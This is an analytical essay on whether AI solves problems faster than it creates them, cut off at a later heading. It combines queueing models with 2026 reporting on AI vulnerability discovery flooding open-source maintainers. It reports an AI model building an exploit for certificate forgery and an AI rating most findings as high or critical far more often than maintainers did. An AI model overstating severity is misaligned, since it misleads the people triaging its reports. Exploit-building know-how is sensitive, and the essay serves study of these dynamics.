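# Does Growing AI Capability Solve Problems Faster Than It Creates Them?

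## The claim that a more capable AI can solve the problems it causes

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested since at least the 1960s that a sufficiently capable machine could solve the problems its use causes. The idea is mainly about AI, but it applies to any tool that makes a society better at solving problems. Such a tool also creates new problems, and the dispute is over whether it solves problems faster than it creates them. Optimists expect that it will, while critics answer that many of today's most serious problems began as solutions to earlier ones.

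A small case has the same structure. A town council buys a road-repair machine that fills potholes three times as fast as the old crew did, and holes start to disappear from the council's list. But the heavy machine breaks the edges of narrow lanes, and its camera detects holes that no inspector had reported. Residents who have grown used to smooth roads also begin to complain about dips they once ignored. A year later the list may well be longer than before the purchase, though that alone would not show whether the town is better off.

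A problem is a state of affairs that someone has reason to change and that takes effort to change. Capability is the range and difficulty of tasks that a system or society can carry out, so the machine raises the town's capability even though its residents are no cleverer. The backlog is the stock of unsolved problems. One can count these problems or weight them by the harm they do. The backlog usually includes latent problems, which nobody has found yet, such as a hole on a lane that no inspector visits, so the council's list includes only the known backlog.

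The closest AI equivalent of the road machine is an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Because an agent works on the roads themselves, it can damage them, unlike a program that only answers questions about potholes.

### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that greater capability will solve every problem its use causes. The council's machine, or a better one bought later, will mend every lane edge the machine breaks. The weak form is that greater capability will reduce the total harm from unsolved problems. Some edges may then stay broken for good, as long as residents suffer less from bad roads overall.

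The strong form does not imply the weak one, because it sets no deadline for solving each problem. Suppose the machine breaks ten edges a week and the council mends each one five years later. Every problem gets solved, but from the fifth year onwards about 2,600 broken edges are awaiting repair at any moment. If the town used to have a few hundred potholes, it is probably worse off than before.

Adding a deadline fixes the logic, but the claim becomes that capability will solve each problem before the problem does serious damage. That is much harder to believe, and a single counterexample would refute it. The weak form is compatible with any number of counterexamples, but its defenders have to provide an account of gains and losses. Only the version with a deadline would justify leaving a problem such as climate change to some later AI.

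### From Good's "last invention" to 2026

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early version of this claim. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he started from the premise that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and concluded that it would be the last invention people ever need to make.

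Good added the condition, which later writers tend to omit, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat also quotes the passage in which Good came closest to claiming that a more capable AI can solve the problems it causes. Good wrote that the machines will create social problems but "might also be able to solve them", along with the problems that microbes and men have created.

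The word "might" makes this weaker than the strong form, and the condition about docility weakens it further. Control is the first problem that such a machine creates, and Good looked to the machine for the answer. But people can rely on that answer only if the machine is already docile, so at least this problem needs some solution before the machine's help is worth having. Good later became more pessimistic. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

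Demis Hassabis put the idea briefly in 2010, when he pitched the AI company DeepMind to investors with a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis now runs Google DeepMind. In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that the plan had, in broad outline, gone "unbelievably well" and that the company might return to that exact mission statement.

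Read literally, "everything else" includes the problems AI causes. Hassabis explained that he had meant only medicine and the big questions of science. DeepMind's AlphaFold is a strong example there. It predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, while about fifty years of laboratory work had yielded roughly 150,000. He also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI laboratories, a problem the industry itself creates. To address it, he proposed regulation nimble enough to keep pace.

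The fullest account of what step two might bring is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He argues that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that even such a system could not complete every scientific and engineering task almost at once. Experiments on cells take time because cells grow at their own speed. Particle physicists who lack data cannot replace it with reasoning. Chaotic systems cannot be predicted far ahead, laws and habits hold up changes that are technically easy, and some physical limits are absolute. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles in the long run, but never all of them.

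Amodei's argument is mostly about how fast AI solves problems. The essay describes a world in which "everything goes right" and largely sets aside the problems AI creates. He turns to those problems in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which uses the same definition of powerful AI, so his worries concern the same level of capability that he thinks could bring the cures.

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that forces that speed up science and forces that slow it down often grow exponentially at the same time. The difference between their growth rates matters greatly in the long run but is hard to measure at the start. The slowing force they have in mind is the ever larger research effort needed for further advances, rather than damage done by AI, but the same reasoning applies when AI causes and solves problems at accelerating rates. They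 add that even an AI far beyond human level would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

### Solutions that breed problems, and problems that are soluble

The opposing view starts from side effects. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) argues that the usual idea of progress leaves out the harm that new technologies do elsewhere and later. Its first part, *Seeing the Bigger Picture*, traces climate change, the danger of nuclear war and the extinction of species to people's attempts to solve other problems. Joseph Tainter and Thomas Homer-Dixon have made similar arguments about the rising complexity of whole societies. The essay's evidence is a series of cases, including asbestos, thalidomide and artificial fertiliser. These show that a solution can do more harm than the problem it removed, but not how often that happens, because the cases were chosen for having gone wrong.

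David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, agrees that problems never stop coming but is still an optimist. Deutsch (2005) ended a talk by proposing to carve two sentences in stone, "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, which Walker hosted, the psychologist Steven Pinker recited Deutsch's credo with a further line, that solutions create new problems which people must then solve.

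*The Bright Side*, an extract from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, argues that people could make any change to the world that the laws of physics don't forbid, if they knew how. For example, a sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics forbids turning that object into the same person in good health. A cure is therefore possible, and doctors lack the knowledge to produce it. Deutsch applies this to every evil, including those that come from human conflict. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan asked him whether war could end, and he said yes, because he thinks all evils are due to lack of knowledge.

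This is the best argument available for the strong form, but it works only without a deadline. Showing that any given problem can be solved does not show how many will remain unsolved at a particular time. Deutsch acknowledges this limit. He calls optimism a way of explaining failure, "not prophesying success", and holds that people fail because they did not know enough in time. He points out that most civilisations have ended, and grants that a machine cannot run experiments instantly, however fast it thinks.

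Deutsch and the Consilience Project disagree about what to do before problems occur. The Consilience Project wants innovators to identify side effects in advance, as far as they reasonably can, and plan how to resolve them. Deutsch objects to relying on prevention, because no precaution can avoid a problem that nobody foresees, and emphasizes the ability to fix problems afterwards. In the town, the two policies are compatible, because the council can weigh the machine before sending it down the lanes and still set aside money for damage it did not expect. The policies conflict when money cannot repair the damage.

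### Three ways for a list to grow

Suppose the council's list has 100 potholes on the day the machine arrives, each at least five centimetres deep. Another 150 such holes are on lanes that no inspector visits, so the full backlog is 250. Over the next year, ignoring ordinary wear, the machine fills 90 of the listed holes, but the list still grows to 180.

| Origin of the entry | Entries after a year | Was the road like this a year ago? |
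|---|---|---|
| Left over from the first list | 10 | Yes |
| Old hole on a lane, found by the camera | 80 | Yes |
| Lane edge broken by the machine | 40 | No |
| Shallow dip that now counts as a hole | 50 | Yes |

Only the 40 broken edges are new damage. The 80 holes the camera found already existed, and another 70 on the lanes have yet to be found. The 50 dips are on the list because the council lowered its threshold from five centimetres to three once repairs became quick. By the old standard, the backlog, including holes not yet found, fell from 250 to 200, while the list grew by 80 per cent.

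Genewein and colleagues mention a much larger case of discovery, in which AI was used to find, validate and draft repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain powers that the system should deny them. The flaws were in the code before the search began, so the number of known flaws rose without the code getting worse. Discovery can still do harm, because knowledge of a flaw can help an attacker and a drafted repair protects nobody until someone installs it.

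Raised standards are harder to classify. If the council learns that three-centimetre dips throw cyclists off their bicycles, the dips were already a latent problem and the new threshold reflects a discovery. If residents have come to expect smoother roads, the roads are the same but people's reasons have changed. Real cases often mix the two. The Consilience Project predicts that people will soon regard the vapours from carpets and construction materials much as they now regard the pesticide DDT. These carpets are already in use, so how much of the change would be discovery depends on how much harm the vapours were doing before anyone objected.

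### Harm, duration and reversibility

A shallow dip and a collapsed bridge would each be one problem even in a perfect count of the backlog. The weak form concerns harm, which depends on how bad a problem is and how long it lasts. A hole that costs drivers £10 a month in tyres and stays open for two years does £240 of damage, while one that costs £200 a month and stays open for a week does about £50.

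Leaded petrol is the extreme case. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, stopped engine knocking by adding a lead compound to petrol. By a raw count, he removed one problem and created one. But according to an essay by The Consilience Project, American cars released more than 200 million pounds of lead into the air in 1979 alone, and the last country to ban leaded petrol did so only in 2021. The essay also cites an estimate that lead poisoning caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. Petrol is only one source of that lead, and the estimate is far above earlier ones, but even a small fraction of those deaths would be a greater harm than knocking in a great many engines.

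The ban also did nothing for people the lead had already injured. Irreversible harm is damage that no later capability can undo, and it is easily confused with damage that is only expensive to undo. The "forever chemicals" known as PFAS, used in waterproof fabrics and nonstick pans, resist breakdown and build up in the environment. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that removing and destroying one small subclass of them would cost about seven thousand times the world's annual output. A cheaper method may be found that makes the contamination reversible, but it would not reverse any deaths the chemicals had already caused. Deutsch holds that every disease has a possible cure, but he makes one exception, for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge that made up the patient's personality.

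These weights can change whether the town is better or worse off. If every hole costs drivers £10 a month, the 90 repairs save £900 a month and the 40 broken edges cost £400, so the machine leaves residents £500 a month better off. The camera's finds and the new threshold don't affect that sum until somebody fills the holes. But if one of the broken edges drains water under a retaining wall and the wall collapses, rebuilding it for £60,000 would use up ten years of savings. If the collapse kills a passer-by, the council has to decide how to weigh a death against damaged tyres before it can say whether total harm went down.

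## How a backlog grows or shrinks

In the town's first year with the road-repair machine, 170 entries joined the council's list and 90 left it, so the list grew by 80. Any backlog at the end of a week equals the backlog at the start, plus the problems that arrived, minus the problems solved, and it can't fall below zero. The arrival rate is the number of new problems created per unit of time. The solving rate is the number fully resolved per unit of time, and a problem counts as resolved only once its fix has been checked and put into use.

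When the camera finds an old hole, the hole counts as an arrival on the council's list but not in the full backlog, which already included it.

*Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) applied this equation to bug reports from open-source software and to security tickets from a logistics company. Using only the dates on which each problem was reported and closed, it estimated the size and output of the repair workforce with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy. The equation is true almost by definition, but the accuracy of these estimates suggests that a queue in front of a limited staff is a fair description of how repair teams work.

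### When capability raises both rates

Greater capability usually raises both the rate at which problems arrive and the rate at which they are solved. In a simple model, problems arrive at a rate of aC^α and are solved at a rate of bC^β, where C is capability. If C is 1 today, a and b are today's rates. The exponents α and β describe how strongly each rate responds to capability. With an exponent of 1, doubling capability doubles the rate, while with an exponent of 0.5, it raises the rate by about 41 per cent.

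The backlog falls only while the solving rate, bC^β, is greater than the arrival rate, aC^α. If β is larger than α, the solving rate is higher once capability passes some level. If α is larger, the arrival rate eventually becomes higher as capability grows, even if it starts far lower. If the two exponents are equal, more capability raises both rates, but whether the backlog grows depends only on a and b.

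Suppose 20 problems now arrive each week and people solve 50, with α at 1 and β at 0.5. The backlog shrinks until capability reaches 6.25 times today's level. Both rates are then 125 a week, and the backlog grows if capability rises further.

The figures can also be reversed, so that at first 50 problems arrive and people solve 20, but solving has the larger exponent. If capability doubles every year, the rate of solving catches up with the rate of arrival after about 2.6 years. By then the backlog has grown by about 3,400 problems, and it doesn't return to its starting size until the end of the fourth year. So there can be years of extra harm even when solving has the larger exponent.

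The exponents determine whether the backlog eventually grows or shrinks, but that outcome may be very far off. In the first case, raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 would delay the turning point until capability was about 9,500 times today's level.

Nobody has measured α and β for a whole society, and capability has no agreed unit. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, raise the same difficulty when they compare AI's capability with people's capacity to control it. The lack of a unit need not change which exponent is larger. For example, on a scale that squared every capability figure, both exponents would halve and the larger one would still be larger. A more serious problem is that the exponents may change as capability grows.

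Even in a narrow field with good data, such comparisons can be close. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asked whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computers or researchers, given that each advance makes the next one harder. In his model, this requires a rate of return above 1 on both the share of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency, meaning how much research it produces per unit of computing. He estimated 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95 per cent interval for efficiency ran from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations, which assumed constant exponents.

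### How long a problem waits

The size of a backlog also affects how long people live with each problem. John Little proved in 1961 that the average number of items in a system equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there, a result known as Little's law. The average wait is therefore the backlog divided by the throughput, the rate at which problems pass through. The town had 2,600 broken lane edges and ten new ones a week, so the average wait was 260 weeks.

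To prove this, suppose an inspector counts the open problems every week and adds up the counts. A problem that stays open for seven weeks adds seven to the sum, so the sum is also the total of all the waits. Dividing the sum by the number of weeks gives the average backlog, and dividing it by the number of problems gives the average wait.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) shows that the law holds exactly over any finite period, regardless of the order in which people deal with the items. It also holds for each class of item, so a council could apply it separately to main roads and lanes.

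The law needs care when a backlog is growing, because over a fixed period it includes only the waiting done within that period, and problems still open at the end have longer to wait. A more useful figure is the current backlog divided by the solving rate. If the crew works through the list in order, this is how long it will take to reach a hole reported today.

### The slowest stage sets the pace

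Solving a problem usually takes several stages. To fix a software flaw, for example, someone has to find it, work out its cause, and write, test and install a repair. Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, teaches that a factory line with unlimited storage between machines produces at the rate of its slowest machine, the bottleneck. Unfinished parts pile up just before it. Speeding up any other machine doesn't increase the line's output, although it may enlarge the pile. Amdahl's law in computing and Baumol's cost disease in economics are related to this rule.

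The biggest pile can form in front of a stage that is not the bottleneck. In one of Gershwin's examples, the first four machines in a line of ten work at 91 per cent of full speed, the fifth at 83 per cent and the last at 77 per cent. The last machine is the bottleneck, but the largest pile forms before the fifth, because the gap between 91 and 83 is wider than the gap between 83 and 77. A long list of unrepaired flaws likewise shows that repair is slower than discovery, but a later stage, such as installing the repairs, may be slower still.

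*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, comparing those who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers. With autonomous agents, the number of commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 180 per cent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

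Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. Because the estimate is above zero and releases did increase, the factory rule holds only loosely here. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) distinguishes the rate at which programmers produce candidate changes from the rate at which trustworthy changes reach users. Only the second rate is close to a solving rate.

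### A program with 10,000 latent flaws

In a hypothetical program with 10,000 latent flaws, ordinary development adds 20 new ones a week, and testers find 0.2 per cent of the latent flaws a week, which is also 20. The repair team could fix 50 a week, so finding flaws is the bottleneck. The known backlog is empty, but the total stays at 10,000, and by Little's law an average flaw survives for 500 weeks, or nearly ten years.

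An AI tool then raises the share of latent flaws found each week from 0.2 to 2 per cent. In the first week the team finds about 200 flaws, fixes 50 and adds the other 150 or so to the known backlog. The number found each week then falls because fewer old flaws remain. After t weeks the program has 1,000 + 9,000e^(−0.02t) latent flaws, and the known backlog is 9,000(1 − e^(−0.02t)) − 30t.

The known backlog grows from zero to a peak of about 4,800 after about 90 weeks, when discoveries have dropped to the 50 a week that the team can fix. It clears after about 299 weeks. The total number of flaws, known and latent, falls by 30 a week throughout, because the team fixes 50 while developers add 20. A manager who watched only the known backlog might see it growing and conclude that the program was deteriorating. By week 299 only about 1,000 flaws are left, almost all latent, and a new flaw lasts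 about 50 weeks on average.

If developers also use AI to write code, and new flaws rise to 60 a week, the total grows by 10 a week and the known backlog never clears. By week 299, the known backlog is close to 10,000 flaws, another 3,000 are still undiscovered, and a newly found flaw waits almost four years for repair.

| Case | New flaws a week | Found each week | Fixing capacity a week | Peak of known backlog | Known backlog clears | Change in total a week |
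|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 0.2% | 50 | 0 | Always clear | 0 |
| AI search | 20 | 2% | 50 | 4,800 | Week 299 | −30 |
| Search twice as fast again | 20 | 4% | 50 | 6,850 | Week 317 | −30 |
| AI search, double fixing capacity | 20 | 2% | 100 | 1,760 | Week 96 | −80 |
| AI search and AI-written code | 20 + 40 | 2% | 50 | No peak | Never | +10 |

Once the search finds flaws faster than the team can fix them, whether the total number of flaws rises or falls depends on whether the team can fix them faster than new ones are added. Faster discovery then changes only how much of the backlog is visible. Doubling the search speed adds about 2,000 flaws to the list at its peak, but the team fixes no more flaws during those weeks.

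Before the AI tool arrived, slow discovery left more than half of the team's capacity idle. After the list clears, the discovery rate still determines how many latent flaws remain. At 2 per cent a week, the latent pool settles at 1,000, where discoveries match the 20 new flaws a week. At 4 per cent, it would settle at 500.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, builds a similar model. It distinguishes between a temporary surge of work, caused by searching a large pool of old flaws, and a lasting flow, caused by new ones. Unlike the example, it also includes flaws that disappear without anyone finding them, when developers simplify a program or retire part of it. If deleting old code removed 15 latent flaws a week, the total in the last case would fall by 5 a week instead of growing by 10.

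The example also assumes that the search keeps finding the same percentage of the remaining flaws. Faghani notes that classical reliability models, such as one by Goel and Okumoto from 1979, make the same assumption. In practice the percentage would probably fall, since a search tends to find the easy flaws first. A falling percentage would make the surge shorter and leave more flaws latent.

The figure of 60 new flaws a week is an assumption, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that in popular repositories, changes written by AI agents were no more likely than changes written by people to contain security smells, which are patterns that often indicate a flaw. Bhati cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding sessions in which agents' code had more vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use).

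The volume of code may matter more than either result. If each commit carried as many flaws as before, 180 per cent more commits would raise new flaws from 20 to 56 a week, more than the team can fix. But if new flaws grew only as fast as releases, by 30 per cent, there would be 26 a week and the backlog would still shrink.

### Weighting by harm and by time

A more general version of Little's law covers total harm, which is what the weak form of the claim is about. *Little's Law and Related Results* (Wolff, 2011) explains that each item can contribute any quantity that builds up over time, instead of adding one to a count. For harm, this means that the average harm per week equals the number of new problems per week multiplied by the average harm each one does before someone solves it. If a problem does harm at a steady rate, its total harm is that weekly rate multiplied by the number of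 weeks it stays open.

Suppose 20 potholes appear in the town each week and 1,000 are waiting for repair at any time, so the average wait is 50 weeks. Two of each week's 20 are on busy roads and cost drivers £100 a week each, while the other 18 cost £1 a week each. If every pothole waits 50 weeks, drivers lose £10,900 a week. If the crew repairs those on busy roads after 5 weeks and the rest after 55, the backlog is still 1,000 but the loss falls to £1,990 a week. Changing the order of repairs cuts the loss by more than four-fifths, even though the crew repairs the same number of potholes each week.

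This gives a capable system another way to help, if it can tell which problems are serious. But in Faghani's model, when findings arrive faster than people can assess them, people rank them less well, and serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. An AI tool that floods a team with reports could therefore increase harm even while the total number of flaws falls. If the tool also ranked the reports well, it would reduce harm.

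### What the model leaves out

The smooth rates in the example leave out bad weeks. Etcibasi and colleagues found that problems arrive in bursts and that some repairs take far longer than average. Even ordinary randomness creates a queue. In a standard model with one repairer and random timing, a capacity of 50 problems a week and an average of 45 arrivals give an average backlog of 9. With an average of 49 arrivals, the average backlog is 49. The smooth equation gives zero in both cases, so it overstates the margin of a society that solves problems only slightly faster than it creates them.

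Problems also interact. Breaking into one computer can give an attacker access to others that trust it, so two flaws may do far more damage together than they would separately. In Faghani's model, unrepaired flaws make it easier for a break-in to spread, and past a threshold the spread sustains itself. A small, stable backlog in tightly connected systems can be more dangerous than a large one in systems that are well separated.

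Faghani simulated 260 connected systems and suggests that separating them can reduce the spread more than faster repair does. But in the reported results for a network with a few heavily connected hubs, doubling repair capacity left a lower risk score (0.66) than weakening the connections by 60 per cent (0.83). Doing both left a score of 0.62. These figures come from invented networks, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its size.

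Adversaries make the harm of a problem grow while it waits. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that attract more attackers the more attackers are already using them. In its main example, defenders find and patch flaws faster than the number of attackers grows, and an average flaw suffers 34 successful attacks before its repair. The paper then doubles both the rate at which flaws attract attackers and the rate at which defenders find and patch flaws. The net growth of attackers rises from 0.15 to 0.55 per unit of time, because attackers still leave at the same rate, while the discovery rate rises only from 0.25 to 0.50. The expected number of attacks becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay hidden long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers. Real attackers are limited in number, and the expected number of attacks is finite in a second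 version of the model, where attackers lose interest over time. But the example shows that giving both sides the same boost can change the balance between them.

Finally, the backlog equation assumes that somebody will still be there to solve the problems. A company that goes bankrupt after a break-in in week 40 never reaches week 299, when its list was due to clear. For irreversible harm, such as the human extinction that Sienicki and Sienicki consider, the chance of that harm in each week of waiting matters more than the average wait.

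## Finding software flaws faster than they can be fixed

In 2026, real software was starting to resemble the hypothetical program with 10,000 latent flaws, as AI models made vulnerabilities much easier to find while people still did most of the checking and fixing. On CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws, the share that the best models found rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

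### From a finding to an installed fix

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw and built an attack that would let a criminal forge the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. The criminal could then run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

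After the flaw was found, someone had to check that it was real and report it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers then wrote a fix, known as a patch, and released it in a new version. Even then, each device stays exposed until its owner or manufacturer installs that version. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

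The wolfSSL flaw is listed as CVE-2026-5194 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue in which authorised organisations give each flaw its own number. The number identifies the flaw, but it doesn't show that the flaw is serious, that anyone has exploited it or that users have installed a patch.

### Twice as many CVEs as in 2025

On 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs published so far that year. The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares the two counts and quotes VulnCheck's Josh Bressers, who thinks most of the increase comes from using AI to search for flaws.

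Part of the increase is administrative. The CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities. But the scoreboard had only 57,883 CVEs for the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,000 a month. Comparing that with CVE.ICU's total suggests that the rate jumped to about 16,000 a month in the autumn. The two sites may count slightly differently, but hardly by enough to explain such a jump.

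As with the holes that the town's camera found, a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that anything got worse. The Linux kernel's count is closer to a record of repairs, because its team normally gives a flaw an identifying number only once a fix exists.

Repair work also grew. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly update in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws Mythos had found.

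### Project Glasswing's 37,966 findings

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 partners, including Cisco and Cloudflare, access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Outsiders can measure only the open-source results, because partners can patch their own products without announcing it.

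VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) harshly criticises how few of Anthropic's findings have been fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, and its public ledger marked 217 (0.6 per cent) as fixed. Since early September, the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the article, called this "a staggering failure". He could trace only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total.

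The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. According to Anthropic's figures for the same date (2026), most candidates had never reached a maintainer.

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
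| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |

Not every report passed through each row of the table in order, because 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. At least 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported directly to maintainers, so maintainers can't be blamed for leaving them unfixed.

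KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explained why VulnCheck counted 217 fixes and Anthropic 629. The smaller number covers only findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the larger includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. By the larger count, maintainers had patched 12 per cent of reported flaws. VulnCheck itself had quoted a dashboard total of 421 patches in September, so on this count maintainers had added about 208 since then, rather than 15.

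Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of findings were real. That rate applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. It is good evidence that the model seldom reports flaws that don't exist, at least among the reviewed findings, but weaker evidence that maintainers can usefully act on each one.

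Even so, 12 per cent is low, partly because many reports were recent. VulnCheck estimated in September that Anthropic had reported less than 10 per cent of its findings, or about 2,600 at most. Roughly half of the 5,087 reports were therefore no more than two months old. Anthropic also warns that it misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But it acknowledged in May that the low number also reflected a real problem, because its reports were adding to the load on already overworked people.

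In the same update, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, though that average presumably leaves out flaws that are still open. About 4,460 reported flaws remained unpatched in November, and maintainers had been patching roughly 25 a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take more than three years. The wait for a serious flaw is probably much shorter, since maintainers can fix serious flaws first and will never fix some of the others.

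In October, Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings, having reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Faster review would mostly have shifted the backlog to software maintainers. Several had already asked the company to slow down, and its policy is to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle.

### Who checks the findings

On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports, without human review, to open-source projects that sign up. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) argues that this solves Anthropic's problem, but solves the maintainers' only if they have time to check the reports themselves.

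How much time maintainers need depends on the quality of the reports. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working attack, because an engineer can confirm those at once.

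The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in May that hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" Mythos findings to one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports, the project decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

These results can all be accurate because a tester may check only whether a program misbehaves as described, while a maintainer also checks whether an attacker could gain anything from it in normal use. Severity ratings also differ. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. If nearly every finding is rated urgent, the ratings no longer help a team fix the most harmful flaws first.

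Anthropic intends its scanner for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and its *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. The restriction protects those projects from more reports, but it also means the service does little for the projects with the longest queues.

Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more people can help to assess and fix them. Over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years had been below high severity, so far fewer now go through the private channel. KIberblick instead limits the number of reports it sends from its own search for flaws. It checked each of 120 findings before sending them to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent.

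### Linux and Firefox

Linux is a harder test because its kernel has around 40 million lines of code. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), private security reports rose from two or three a week two years earlier to between five and ten a day in 2026. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still directs its development, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", and by September maintainers could barely keep up.

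The number of fixes was rising as well. A typical release used to fix about 500 CVEs. That rose to around 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in version 7.2. Most of the flaws were minor or affected obsolete parts of the kernel. Maintainers also removed a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an early digital telephone standard. Together these had contained dozens of CVEs, and removing them also eliminated any undiscovered flaws in that code.

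In November there was better news about BPF, the part of the kernel that lets users load small programs into it while it is running, after automatic checks that they are safe. Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, passed on a claim by "Alexei" that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) identifies him as the BPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov. The test version Torvalds was announcing included 40 changes by Starovoitov, a dozen of which added or corrected tests.

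Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true" and thought that most other areas had not reached that point. He gave no figures for reports or fixes. If the claim is right, the known backlog in BPF has passed its peak, but the remaining reports could take a long time to clear. The backlog could be shrinking because searchers are running out of flaws to find or because maintainers are fixing them faster.

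The browser Firefox is a clearer case of quick repair. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the stronger Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update.

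Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code and can release a new version themselves. Most browsers then update automatically, which also shortens the last stage. Anthropic saw a similar pattern among companies using its Claude Security tool, where the model helped patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually go through volunteers. Finding flaws faster can therefore lengthen the backlog of a project that relies on volunteers, even though it can help a company clear its own.

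### Patches that cause outages

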